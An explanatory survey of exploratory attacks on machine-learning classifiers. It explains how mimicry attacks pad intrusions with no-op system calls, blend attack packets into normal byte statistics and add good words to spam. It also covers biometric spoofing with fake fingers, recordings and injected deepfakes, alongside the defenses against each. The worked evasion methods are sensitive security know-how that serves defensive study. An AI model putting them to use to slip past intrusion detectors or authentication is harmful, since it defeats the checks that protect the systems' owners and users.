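# Mimicry, spoofing and reverse engineering as exploratory attacks on machine learning: a comparison

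## What an attack on a working classifier is

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might sort email into spam and legitimate mail, network traffic into normal use and intrusion, or voice recordings into the account holder's and other people's. In machine learning, the program learns its sorting rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it. Many security systems depend on such classifiers, so spammers, intruders and impostors have a reason to attack them. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defenses against them.

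Researchers call an attack exploratory when it targets a trained classifier rather than the examples from which the classifier learns. Mimicry, spoofing and reverse engineering are all called exploratory attacks. In a mimicry attack, the attacker gives a malicious input the measured properties of normal inputs so that the classifier lets it through. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) introduced the idea for intruders who hide a break-in from detection software. In a spoofing attack, the attacker presents a false identity, source or physical trait as genuine. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) gives the example of a fake biometric trait. Reverse engineering means learning how a classifier decides from the answers it returns, and in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) require learning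 only enough to construct an attack. Mimicry and spoofing aim to get a false input accepted, while reverse engineering aims to gain knowledge, which the attacker may then use for mimicry or spoofing or simply keep.

### Features, training and the decision boundary

A spam filter classifies messages by their features, which are measurable properties such as whether a particular word occurs or what the header contains. The designer picks the features and gives a learning algorithm a large set of messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. The algorithm searches for the rule that makes the fewest or least serious errors on those messages. The filter then classifies new, unlabelled mail. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call these periods the training stage and the deployment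 stage. The stages can overlap, because many filters retrain periodically on mail that arrived during deployment.

For a sense of scale, take the filters that Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, built from 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004. They kept every feature that occurred at least ten times, which left just under 290,000. One of their two filters used naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. It compares how often a word turns up in spam and in legitimate mail, takes the logarithm of the ratio, and adds up the results:

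$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_i \log\frac{P(X_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(X_i\mid \text{legit})}$$

Here $X_i$ is the value of the $i$-th feature, and the first term reflects how much incoming mail is spam. Each word therefore has a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter labels a message spam if the total exceeds a threshold. The other filter, a maximum entropy model, has the same form but calculates its weights differently.

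Suppose the first term is zero, the threshold is 1, and the weights are 1.4 for "mortgage" and −0.8 for "agenda". A message whose only weighted word is "mortgage" scores 1.4, so the filter blocks it. Adding "agenda" lowers the score to 0.6, and the message goes through. Every possible message can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each feature. The decision boundary is the surface that separates the points the filter labels spam from those it labels legitimate, and the two messages lie on either side of it. For a filter made of weights and a threshold, the boundary is flat, which means a line with two features and a plane with three. Other kinds of classifier have curved boundaries.

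No boundary gets every message right. In security work "positive" conventionally means malicious, so a false negative is spam that the filter labels legitimate, and a false positive is a legitimate message that it labels spam. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Lowd and Meek fixed the false positive rate at 10%, which is high, although some of these errors came from users who had mislabelled their own mail. They also briefly tried 5% and found the resulting filters easier to attack, because lowering the false positive rate means raising the threshold, and blocked spam then needs to change less to get under it.

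### The assumption that an adversary breaks

Learning from past examples makes sense only if later inputs resemble them. Formally, this is the stationarity assumption that training data and later data come from the same probability distribution. Biggio and colleagues write this as $p_{\mathrm{tr}}(X,Y)=p_{\mathrm{ts}}(X,Y)$, where $X$ is the features, $Y$ is the true class, and the subscripts refer to training and testing (which includes everything the classifier handles in use). The usual way of checking a classifier relies on the same assumption. A designer holds back some of the collected data, measures the error rate on it, and uses that rate to predict the error rate in use.

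Data can drift without anyone's malice, but an adversary reacts to the classifier. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) observe in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* that attackers gain nothing from samples the defender blocks. Attackers therefore have every reason to concentrate on the samples that get through. For example, a filter might miss one spam message in a hundred on the held-back data. If spammers work out what the missed messages have in common and send only messages like them, the filter may miss nearly all of next month's spam. The original error rate was measured correctly, but on a mix of messages that spammers no longer send.

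Defenders usually respond by retraining on the new attacks or adding features that catch them, and attackers then study the new version. Biggio and colleagues call this a reactive arms race and would rather have designers simulate likely attacks before deployment. To do that, designers need an account of the kinds of attack.

### Three axes for sorting attacks

The most influential early account is the taxonomy of Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*. Its first axis, influence, separates causative from exploratory attacks. A causative attack influences learning through control over training data, and many people now call it poisoning. An exploratory attack exploits the classifier's mistakes without affecting its training: the attacker can send new inputs and may be able to observe what the classifier does with them. (Later authors have used "exploratory"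 in somewhat different senses.)

Barreno and colleagues define the difference using a game. In the exploratory version, the defender first chooses a learning procedure $H$, and the attacker chooses a procedure $A_E$ for producing inputs. A training set $X$ is then drawn from a distribution that the attacker cannot influence, and learning yields the classifier $f=H(X)$. After learning, the attacker's procedure produces a new distribution of inputs, $P_E=A_E(X,f)$, and the outcome for both sides depends on how $f$ performs on data from $P_E$. In the causative version, the attacker also chooses a procedure $A_T$ that determines where the training data come from, and so can influence the classifier itself.

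The second axis is the security violation. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the classifier as a false negative, while an availability attack denies service to legitimate users, usually through false positives. The third axis, specificity, is a spectrum from targeted attacks, which concern one particular input, to indiscriminate attacks, which concern a broad class of inputs. The axes are independent, so there are at least eight classes of attack.

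Spam supplies an example for each combination of influence and violation:

- **Causative, integrity.** A spammer with a sales pitch in preparation sends harmless messages made of the same words in a different order. A filter that counts words and ignores their order learns to accept them, and the pitch follows. The plan fails if the filter does not retrain in time.
- **Causative, availability.** The attacker sends spam that also contains ordinary words. After retraining, the filter associates those words with spam and begins to block normal mail.
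- **Exploratory, integrity.** The spammer misspells the telltale words or swaps them for rarer synonyms. There is a limit to this, because a garbled advertisement sells less. The attack is targeted if one particular message has to get through, and indiscriminate if any of several campaigns would do.
- **Exploratory, availability.** The spammer puts the victim's address in the "From" line of a huge mailing, and the victim's inbox fills up with bounced messages, vacation replies and angry letters.

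In the last example, oddly, the filter need not make any mistake, because the bounces and complaints really aren't spam. Barreno and colleagues found few exploratory availability attacks on the learned part of a system, and they suspect that someone who wants to deny service but cannot influence the training has easier ways to do it.

Mimicry and spoofing are usually exploratory integrity attacks. Reverse engineering fits that category less well, because working out a filter's rule does not by itself deliver any spam. Biggio and colleagues' version of the taxonomy can include it under privacy violations, a category on their second axis in which the attacker obtains confidential information from the classifier.

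### The attacker's goal, knowledge and resources

Two attacks in the same class can differ greatly in difficulty. A spammer who has a copy of the filter and one who has never received a reply from it may both be attempting an exploratory integrity attack. Researchers therefore also describe the attacker, generally by goal, knowledge and resources (Biggio and colleagues call resources "capability").

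An attacker needs a more specific goal than beating the filter. One spammer wants as much of a mailing as possible to get through. Another wants to deliver an ideal sales pitch with as few changes as possible, and minds losing the product's name more than most other words. Lowd and Meek model this second goal by assigning a cost to each change from the ideal message. The attacker in Sethi and Kantardzic wants attacks that are varied as well as successful, because a defender can blacklist a message that arrives ten thousand times in the same form.

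Biggio and colleagues list five things an attacker may or may not know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm together with the kind of rule it produces, the parameters of that rule, and any feedback the classifier gives. Vassilev and colleagues use a coarser scale. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send it inputs and see the outputs, and a gray-box attacker falls in between.

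Papers use these labels inconsistently, so a reader comparing results should check what each paper assumes the attacker knows. Sethi and Kantardzic describe their attacks as black-box, yet their attacker knows the number, type and range of the features. Vassilev and colleagues count knowledge of the feature representation among the gray-box assumptions. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm, arguing that it is better to overestimate an attacker than to underestimate one. That is sensible for a defender, but a successful attack under such an assumption proves less about what an ordinary criminal could do.

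Resources cover which inputs the attacker controls, which features they can change, and by how much. Real attacks face constraints that a diagram of feature space doesn't show. Some features change together, and making an intrusion look innocent is useless if the intrusion no longer works. Resources also include what Sethi and Kantardzic call the exploration budget, the number of test inputs the attacker can submit before the defender notices or the money runs out. They add that the eventual attack should contain far more inputs than the budget, since otherwise the exploration isn't worthwhile.

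### Attacks with and without probes

A probe, or query, is an input that the attacker sends to learn from the answer. In the exploratory game, $A_E$ may use information about the classifier $f$, and probing is one way to get it. An attacker who already knows enough about the training data and the algorithm may not need probes to find inputs that evade $f$.

Lowd and Meek measured how much seeing a filter's verdicts helps a spammer, using their 2004 filters. In what they call a passive attack, the spammer gets no feedback and has to guess which words the filter associates with legitimate mail. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, perhaps because so many spammers were already adding them. Words that were much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam did far better. With the right source of text, fewer than 150 of them got half of the blocked spam past either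 filter. But the best source against one filter was the worst against the other, and a passive attacker cannot find out which filter is in place. In an active attack, where the spammer could send test messages and see the verdicts, 30 words were enough to get half of the blocked spam through.

Those filters are obsolete, and the figures are not evidence about today's mail services. But probing is still practical against far more complicated models. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can evade classifiers with fairly few queries, typically under 1,000.

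The obvious countermeasure is to deny the attacker feedback. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) lists the ways a spammer might get feedback from a filter: non-delivery reports, error messages from the receiving mail server, and web bugs, which are tiny remote images that reveal when somebody has opened a message. Virus Bulletin argues that an active attack fails trivially without these. That seems right for an attacker who has no other access to the filter, but it is less reassuring when the attacker can become a user. Anyone can open an account with a public mail service, send messages to it and look in the junk folder. Some systems also have to give feedback to be useful, such as a login page, which has to reveal whether the login succeeded.

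Defenders can partly control how much each answer reveals. Some classifiers return a confidence score, which lets the attacker see whether a small change helped even when the label stays the same. Others return only the label, so the attacker can't tell which changes help until an input crosses the decision boundary. Reverse engineering requires answers of some kind, while mimicry and spoofing can proceed without any, although a good answer makes them easier.

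### A toy login system

An invented login system has all of these parts and is small enough to check by hand. It has two stages, and a visitor must pass both.

Stage one decides whether the visitor is a human being or a program. It resembles an example in Sethi and Kantardzic, where a classifier tells people from bots by the speed of their mouse and the time they take to click. The toy version uses two features, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The first, $x_1$, is click time, with higher values for slower clicks. The second, $x_2$, is the irregularity of the mouse movement. Stage one accepts the visitor as human if

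$$x_1+x_2\ge 1.$$

Its decision boundary is the straight line from the point (1, 0) to the point (0, 1). A visitor with $x_1=0.7$ and $x_2=0.5$ has a total of 1.2 and passes. A simple script that clicks almost instantly and moves the pointer in a nearly straight line might have 0.1 on both features and fail. A real person in a hurry with 0.4 on both also fails and is a false positive.

In stage two, the visitor claims to be a particular account holder and speaks a phrase. The system compares the recording with the voice on file for that account, computes a match score between 0 and 1, and accepts the claimed identity if the score is at least 0.8. An account holder with a bad cold who scores 0.75 is a false positive here, and a stranger who claims the account and scores 0.81 is a false negative. Accepting that stranger would have been correct in stage one, because the stranger is human.

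## Mimicry attacks make malicious input look normal

The script that failed stage one of the toy login system could pass it by waiting before each click and shaking the pointer a little. The classifier measures only click time and irregularity, so the script would now look human. In a mimicry attack, the attacker generally changes the features the detector measures and leaves the harmful part of the input alone.

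### Hiding an intrusion among system calls

A program has to ask the operating system to open a file, write to disk or start another program, and each of these requests is called a system call. Programs make many system calls in fairly repetitive patterns, and an intruder who takes over a program usually has to make them too to do any damage. Some intrusion detectors therefore record the calls a program makes in normal use and raise an alarm when the pattern changes.

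Wagner and Soto studied a detector of this kind called pH, which descends from a design by Stephanie Forrest and colleagues. In that design, the detector slides a window six calls long over the program's activity during a period without attacks and stores every six-call sequence in a database. Later it slides the same window over new activity and counts the sequences that aren't in the database. pH also slows the program down, by an amount that grows with the number of unfamiliar sequences among the last 128 calls.

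The principle is easier to see with windows of three. Suppose the detector has observed only this normal trace:

open, read, write, close, open, read

The detector has stored four windows: (open, read, write), (read, write, close), (write, close, open) and (close, open, read). An intruder wants to open a file, write to it and close it. The sequence open, write, close is a single window that isn't among the four, so it sets off the alarm. But the intruder can add a read and discard the result. The sequence then becomes open, read, write, close. Both of its windows are stored, so the intruder can still write to the file without setting off the alarm.

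Wagner and Soto use the term "no-op" for an added call like this, which has no effect that matters to the attacker. They found that an attacker can turn nearly any call into a no-op by giving it an invalid argument. A request to open a file that doesn't exist, for example, fails and does nothing, yet the detectors they knew of recorded the call and ignored the failure. The few possible exceptions include exit, which ends the program whatever its argument.

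Many detectors also ignored the calls' arguments, so they treated opening a shared code library and opening the password file as the same event. An intruder might then need no extra calls and could wait until the program was about to open a file, then substitute a different file name.

### Testing for a disguise with finite automata

Trying out no-ops by hand would be slow. Wagner and Soto turned the search into a standard problem about finite automata, which are simple machines that move between a fixed number of states as they read a sequence. Let $A$ be the set of call sequences that the detector accepts without an alarm, and let $M$ be the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's purpose. A mimicry attack exists exactly when some sequence belongs to both:

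$$A\cap M\neq\varnothing$$

The detector is already close to being an automaton. With windows of three, whether it accepts the next call depends only on the previous two, so each state is a pair of calls. (With windows of six, a state is five calls.) Every stored window gives one permitted move between states, and anything else leads to an alarm state that the automaton can't leave. If the attack consists of the calls $M_1,\dots,M_n$ and $N$ is the set of calls that can serve as no-ops, the disguised versions are

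$$M=N^*M_1N^*M_2N^*\cdots N^*M_nN^*$$

where $N^*$ means any number of no-ops, including zero. A program can combine the two automata and search for a path that finishes the attack without ever reaching the alarm state. In Wagner and Soto's experiments the search took less than a second.

In the example, the four windows form a loop. After write and close, the only call that raises no alarm is open, followed by read, write and close again. An intruder who takes control just after a close can carry out the attack directly. If the attack needed two writes, the intruder would complete the loop between them with a failed close, a failed open and a read of nothing. If the attack had to start another program, padding would not help, because no stored window contains the call for doing so.

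Wagner and Soto ran into this limit. They trained pH on a file server over two days of hundreds of large downloads, then chose a published attack on that server more or less at random. The attack made 15 system calls, and pH detected it. Their search for a disguised version failed because normal use never led to three of the calls the attack relied on. They then rewrote the attack by hand so that it added a fully privileged account to the password file instead of giving the intruder an interactive session. The new version needed eight calls. This time the search found a sequence of well over a hundred calls, nearly all of them no-ops, which produced no unfamiliar windows.

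The detector did force the attacker to give up the original attack. Whether that matters depends on what the intruder wanted, but an extra privileged account is still a substantial gain. There is less evidence on whether the attack would have worked in practice. Wagner and Soto never built the disguised sequence into a working attack. They checked it with stide, a stricter detector based on the same kind of windows, which found no mismatches against the database. They tested only one attack on one server program under one configuration, which they considered enough to establish a risk but not to measure it.

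The attacker in this experiment sends no probes. Wagner and Soto assume that the detection program will leak or be public, and that machines running the same software will have similar databases of normal behavior. An attacker could collect databases from several such machines and use only the windows common to all of them. The attacker can miss some of the target's windows, because one acceptable path is enough. Wagner and Soto didn't test how well this method works, and normal behavior would be harder to imitate if the databases varied from machine to machine.

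### Attacks that exploit the length of the window

Tan, Killourhy and Maxion also studied stide in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits* (2002). They first looked for the detector's weaknesses and then altered common attacks to exploit them. The weakness they used is that a detector with a finite window can't detect an anomaly longer than the window.

The sequence close, open, read, write never occurs in the toy trace. But a detector with windows of three divides it into (close, open, read) and (open, read, write), both of which it has stored, so it raises no alarm. With windows of four, it would flag the sequence. If an attacker can rearrange an attack so that everything unusual about it spans more calls than the window, the detector will miss it, however carefully the defender collected the normal data.

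The defender can use a longer window, but this can also flag harmless programs. For example, a program that finishes copying one file and starts copying the next also makes the calls close, open, read, write, but the defender's short trace ended too early to include them in that order. A longer window allows more possible sequences, so the detector needs more normal data to cover the harmless ones and produces more false positives until it has that data. The defender still has to choose a length, and an attacker who knows that length can work around it.

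Wagner and Soto thought the results of Tan and colleagues agreed with their own, although the methods differed. Wagner and Soto searched the set of accepted sequences for an attack, while Tan and colleagues started from a blind spot and modified the attack to fall within it.

### Matching the statistics of network traffic

A detector that monitors a busy network has very little time to check each packet, so it tends to use simple statistics. One such detector, PAYL, records how often each byte value occurs in normal packets of a given length and how much that frequency varies. It then gives each new packet an anomaly score based on how much its byte frequencies differ from the normal ones, and treats the packet as suspicious if the score is above a threshold.

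PAYL was good at catching polymorphic attacks, which encrypt themselves differently each time so that no two copies share a recognizable pattern. The copies still differ from web traffic, which consists mostly of printable characters. A polymorphic blending attack removes this difference. *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, by Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, describes an attacker who already controls a machine that communicates with the target. The attacker observes normal packets on their way to the target and profiles them the same way PAYL does. The attacker then encrypts the harmful code by substitution, replacing its most common bytes with the most common bytes of normal traffic. The packet also has to carry a small decryption routine and the table that reverses the substitution. Finally, the attacker adds padding to correct the remaining differences.

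The amount of padding follows from a short calculation. Let $f(x_i)$ be the normal frequency of byte $x_i$, let $\hat f(x_i)$ be its frequency in the substituted code, and let $L$ be the length of that code. The byte that is most overused determines the result:

$$\delta=\max_i\frac{\hat f(x_i)}{f(x_i)}$$

Padding can't remove a byte, only dilute it, so the finished text must have length $\delta L$. The attacker adds $L(\delta f(x_i)-\hat f(x_i))$ copies of each byte. Suppose that normal traffic is 50% a, 25% b and 25% c, and the substituted code has eight bytes: four a's, three b's and one c. Here b is the most overused, at 37.5% instead of 25%, so $\delta=1.5$ and the finished text has 12 bytes. Two more a's and two more c's make the match exact. (The calculation leaves out the decryption routine and the table, for which the attacker has to adjust $f$ beforehand.)

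Fogla and colleagues tested the method on about 15 days of web traffic to their own department from November 2004. PAYL was trained on 14 days, over four million packets, and the attacker had access to the remaining day. As a baseline they used CLET, a public tool that pads attacks towards normal frequencies but doesn't substitute bytes, and they set PAYL's thresholds so that it caught every CLET attack. The blended attacks scored far below those thresholds. Between 8 and 40 packets of a given length were enough for the attacker's copied profile to stabilize.

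They then made the thresholds much stricter. Even at a setting where a tenth of normal packets would trigger an alarm, the attacker could get through by spreading the code over five packets of 730 bytes, because every packet then had more room for padding. Shorter packets of 418 bytes made the attack harder, and at the strictest setting some versions failed, though others still succeeded.

PAYL can also record the frequencies of pairs of neighboring bytes, which captures some information about their order. Blended packets scored higher under this version, but so did normal packets. The defender therefore had to raise the threshold to keep false positives down, which removed most of the advantage. Fogla and colleagues judged the pair model only marginally better at detecting attacks, and it needs far more storage.

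Matching pairs is computationally harder for the attacker, however. Fogla and Lee (2006), in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, treated a range of network detectors as automata, much as Wagner and Soto had done for system calls. They proved that finding the best blending attack is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. Wagner and Soto's search took under a second, but it inserted no-ops, which can go anywhere independently of each other. An encryption key applies to the whole attack, so if the attacker replaces one byte with "e" to suit the first line, the same replacement happens in every other line, where it may fit badly.

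The proof shows that the optimization problem is difficult, but that difficulty is a poor defense because PAYL has a threshold, so the attacker only needs a match that is close enough. Fogla and Lee showed how to use general-purpose solvers on the problem, and also gave a quick method that improves a key incrementally.

### Good words in spam

The good-word attack is mimicry in a simpler setting. The spammer leaves the advertisement as it is and adds words typical of legitimate mail. In tests by Lowd and Meek, these words worked far better than random ones.

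A good word is one that appears more often in legitimate mail than in spam, so not every common word qualifies. A good word lowers a naive Bayes score by the same amount wherever it appears, so it doesn't have to fit the sales pitch. The spammer can paste a list of good words at the bottom of the message, where a human reader will ignore them but the filter will still count them.

Virus Bulletin mentions a countermeasure that relies on a word's probability only if an attacker is unlikely to know whether the word belongs to a particular person's vocabulary. The filter moves the probabilities of common words to 0.5, which makes them neutral. In the earlier example with "mortgage" at 1.4 and "agenda" at −0.8, "agenda" would no longer affect the score, and the message would stay blocked. Neutralizing common words also discards some valid evidence. The method suits one person's filter better than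 one that serves millions, which has no private vocabulary to protect.

### Moving towards known legitimate samples

Spam filters of this kind have a flat decision boundary, and the attacker can push in one direction until the message is across. With a curved boundary, it is less clear where to go. Biggio, Corona and colleagues gave a general method in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013). Their attacker looks for the input $x$ that minimizes

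$$\hat g(x)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}$$

The first term, $\hat g(x)$, is the attacker's estimate of the classifier's score, where a higher score means more malicious. It may come from a surrogate model, the attacker's own imitation of the target. The points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are legitimate samples that the attacker has collected. The function $k$ shrinks as $x$ moves away from one of these samples, and $h$ determines how quickly. The sum therefore estimates how densely legitimate samples lie around $x$, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to that density. The function $d$ measures how far the attacker has moved from the original malicious input, $x^0$, and $d_{\max}$ is the furthest the attacker is willing or able to go.

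Without the second term, the attacker only follows the estimated score downhill. A classifier also assigns scores to regions where it had no training examples, and the attacker's estimate may be badly wrong there. The search can also get stuck where the score is flat. The density term pulls the search towards regions where legitimate samples exist, because the true classifier is likely to classify the attacker's sample as legitimate there too.

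Biggio, Corona and colleagues illustrated the effect by altering an image of a handwritten 3 until a classifier labeled it a 7. Without the density term ($\lambda=0$), the score fell quickly, but the resulting image didn't look like a 7. With $\lambda=10$, the score fell more slowly and the image came to resemble a mixture of the two digits. The density term guards against errors in the attacker's estimate of the score, but if the estimate is accurate, getting past the classifier can take more changes with the term than without it.

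In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) tried both approaches on PDFrate, a working online service that classified PDF files as malicious or harmless from features of their structure and metadata. Their tool, Mimicus, could make a malicious file's features resemble those of a chosen harmless file, or follow the gradient of the classifier's score, with a density term added. In the weakest scenario the attacker knew only the features, and in the others the attacker also had the training data, the details of the classifier, or both. PDFrate's scores and detection accuracy fell substantially even under simple attacks.

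PDFrate was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained somewhat differently. A disguised file that fools only some of the trees may still be classified as harmless by a modest majority. In *When a Tree Falls*, Smutz and Stavrou (2016) proposed a defense that adds a third verdict, "uncertain", for files on which the trees disagree too much. On traffic from a real network, the trees agreed strongly about the vast majority of files, while most evasion attempts, including those made with Mimicus, were classified as uncertain.

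This result is useful because the defender needs no examples of the attack beforehand. But an uncertain file isn't necessarily malicious, so somebody still has to decide what to do with it. Blocking all such files would produce false positives on harmless but unusual documents. An attacker who knows about the rule can also try to make nearly all of the trees classify a malicious file as benign, instead of just over half. This is harder, but if every tree misclassifies the file, there is no disagreement to warn the defender.

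### The disguise has to leave the harm intact

In all of these attacks, the attacker can change only what the harmful part doesn't need. Wagner and Soto could add a hundred no-ops, but had to give up the interactive session. Šrndić and Laskov put their additions in a part of the file that PDF viewers skip, so the document still opened and the attack still ran. A spammer can add any number of good words as long as the customer still finds the product.

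Network attacks show the constraint most clearly. The attack that Fogla and colleagues used had to begin with a 99-byte section that exploits the target's weakness, and the machine had to be able to read the decryption routine before decrypting anything. The attacker can vary parts of both sections but cannot encrypt either one to make it look normal. Fogla and Lee point out that if these sections alone deviate from normal by more than the threshold, no successful blending attack exists.

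Defenders can counter mimicry by measuring things that the attack can't do without. Wagner and Soto suggest recording the arguments that a program passes to its system calls, as well as which calls fail and with what error. Padding an attack with failed calls would then produce a conspicuous number of failures. The intruder could switch to harmless calls that succeed, but would have fewer to choose from. Wagner and Soto also recommend keeping the database of normal behavior as small and precise as possible, since every unnecessary entry is one more step that an attacker can use.

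For network traffic, Fogla and colleagues recommend detectors that consider what the bytes mean, for example by checking whether a packet contains executable code. A blended packet has the byte frequencies of a web request, but it still carries a program. This analysis is slower than counting bytes, which was chosen for its speed.

Their other suggestion is to keep part of the detector secret. The detector could record pairs of bytes a certain distance apart, rather than neighboring bytes, and choose the distance at random during training. An attacker who knew the rest of the method would still have to guess the distance. Satisfying several such models with different distances at once would be even harder, although each model adds overhead. Fogla and colleagues had only preliminary results for this idea, and an attacker who can send probes and observe the alarms might be able to work out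 the distance.

### Mimicry against provenance graphs

Later detectors for individual machines keep more context than a window of system calls. They build a provenance graph, which records which processes started which others and which files and network connections they used. If a document viewer writes a file, and another process runs that file and contacts an unknown server, the graph links these events even if they happen hours apart. An intruder can't break the link just by inserting calls to fill a window.

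Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023) found in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* that this doesn't stop mimicry, at least for the detectors they tested. A graph of a whole machine is far too large to compare directly with past graphs, so the detectors summarize it, for instance by describing the small neighborhoods around its nodes. An attacker can change this summary by making the malicious processes perform additional activity copied from harmless ones. On public datasets, the researchers evaded the detectors every time without altering the underlying attack. The incriminating links were still in the graph, but they were surrounded by enough ordinary behavior that the summary looked normal.

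## Spoofing attacks present a false identity or source

A script that waits before each click and shakes the pointer can pass stage one of the toy login system, but stage two requires the account holder's voice. The attacker needs a sound that the system will accept as that particular person's voice. A recording might work, and playing it would be a spoofing attack.

*'Security Theater'* (Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu, 2018) cites a paper on spoofing with fake faces and fingerprints, which are examples from biometrics, the recognition of people by bodily or behavioral traits. Spoofing also includes forging the sender of an email or the source of a network packet, and Sethi and Kantardzic count phishing websites that look like real ones as well.

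### From the sensor to the decision

A biometric system first enrolls its users. It records each person's trait and stores a summary of it, called a template. When somebody later claims to be an enrolled user, the check has four steps:

1. A sensor, such as a camera, microphone or fingerprint scanner, captures the trait.
2. A program extracts features from the captured signal. For a fingerprint, these are usually the points where ridges end or fork.
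3. A matcher compares the features with the template of the claimed person and returns a score, which is higher the more alike they are.
4. The system accepts the claim if the score reaches a threshold.

Two error rates describe this process in ordinary use. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors the system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine users it turns away. Engineers normally measure the false acceptance rate with zero-effort impostors, who present their own face or finger and claim to be somebody else. As with the spam filters, moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other.

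A presentation attack occurs at step one, when the attacker holds something up to the sensor, such as a printed photograph. The sensor itself works as it should. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, consider this the most important practical threat because it takes no advanced technical skill, so the number of possible attackers is very large.

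An injection attack enters between steps one and two. The attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds a digital signal to the rest of the system, for example with software that poses as a phone's camera and supplies a prepared video. The same video could be played on a screen in front of a real camera, but the injected version has no screen glare or device edges, so a defense that looks for those traces will find nothing. To stop injection, the system has to establish that the signal came from a real sensor and that nobody replaced it on the way. This is fairly easy at a guarded airport gate but much harder when the check runs on the attacker's own phone.

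### Recordings, artifacts and synthetic traits

The easiest way to fake a biometric trait is to copy it. People post photographs of their faces online and speak where others can record them, but fingerprints take more work to copy. To make the fake fingers in Akhtar (2012), *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, a doctoral thesis, volunteers pressed a finger into a plasticine-like material, and the researchers filled the mold with silicone, latex, gelatin or alginate. Real victims seldom cooperate, so an attacker may have to work from a print left on a surface. *Risk Evaluation for Spoofing against a Sensor Supplied with Liveness Detection* (2011) found that fakes from direct casts worked better than fakes from indirect ones, and that quality depended on how good the original fingerprint was.

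A recording contains only what the person happened to say. If the toy login system asks for a new random phrase each time, last week's recording is useless. Speech synthesis removes this protection, since it can produce any text in the victim's voice, and so does voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), a paper introducing a public collection of fake speech, lists both as threats to speaker verification, along with replayed recordings and human impersonation. (Speaker verification is the check in stage two, whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be.)

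Face spoofing developed similarly. A printed photograph fails when the system asks the person to turn their head, but an attacker can comply by using software that puts the victim's face over their own as they move. The attacker can show this synthetic face to the camera on a screen, which is a presentation attack, or feed it directly into the system, which is an injection attack. The term "deepfake" covers both cases because it describes only how the signal was made.

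### Why an accurate matcher accepts a good fake

The matcher is built to determine whose trait a sample shows. Its designers tune it to give high scores when two samples come from the same person and low scores when they come from different people. A latex copy of the account holder's finger fits neither case, but it has the account holder's ridges, so a high score is the correct result for that task. None of the four steps checks whether a live person is presenting the finger.

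Improving the matcher may not help against spoofing. A better fingerprint matcher can recognize a finger from a smudged or partial impression, but a mediocre fake produces a similar impression, so the matcher may accept that too.

Real fakes are imperfect, though. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues examined the scores of many fake fingerprints and faces and found that they lay between those of zero-effort impostors and those of genuine users. They modeled the score of a fake, $S^F$, as a mixture:

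$$S^F=\alpha S^G+(1-\alpha)S^I$$

Here $S^G$ is a score drawn from genuine users, $S^I$ is one drawn from zero-effort impostors, and $\alpha$ measures how close the fake is to the real trait. Suppose a genuine user scores 0.9, an impostor scores 0.2, and the threshold is 0.8. A fake with $\alpha=0.4$ scores 0.48 and fails, while one with $\alpha=0.9$ scores 0.83 and passes. For high-impact attacks, the researchers used an average $\alpha$ close to 0.4 for a fingerprint matcher and close to 0.9 for a face matcher.

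An average can mislead because the same technique produces both good and bad copies, so the model draws a new $\alpha$ for every fake. The spread was especially wide among fingerprints. Many fakes scored like a stranger's finger, but some scored like the real finger, and an attacker who can try several casts needs only one that does.

### Checking for a live person

Liveness detection checks whether a sample comes from a live person, which the matcher does not check. A detector may look for depth in a face, the dots of a printed image, or the way light passes through skin. It may also prompt the user to blink or read out a number. Presentation attack detection is a broader term for any method of telling an artifact from a genuine presentation, including methods that look for the artifact without testing for life.

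Each such clue gives the attacker something to imitate. One of the face collections that Biggio, Fumera and colleagues used contains photographs bent to simulate movement and others with the eyes cut out to simulate blinking. A test for movement or blinking stops a flat, still photograph but may accept these. Special sensors can also be fooled. *Risk Evaluation for Spoofing* studied scanners that examine a finger under several wavelengths of light, and fakes deceived them whether or not the finger's owner had cooperated. That work is fifteen years old, so it is weak evidence about the scanners on sale now.

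The detector usually comes before the matcher and discards suspected fakes. *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (2021) describes this arrangement for speaker verification and argues that testers should assess the detector and the verifier together.

### How testers count the errors

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing presentation attack detection. Its 2023 edition defines three rates that matter here:

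- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attack presentations that the detector classifies as genuine. Testers calculate it separately for each type of artifact.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the detector classifies as attacks.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impostors' attack presentations that the whole system accepts, after both the detector and the matcher have had their say. Testers calculate this rate for each type of artifact too.

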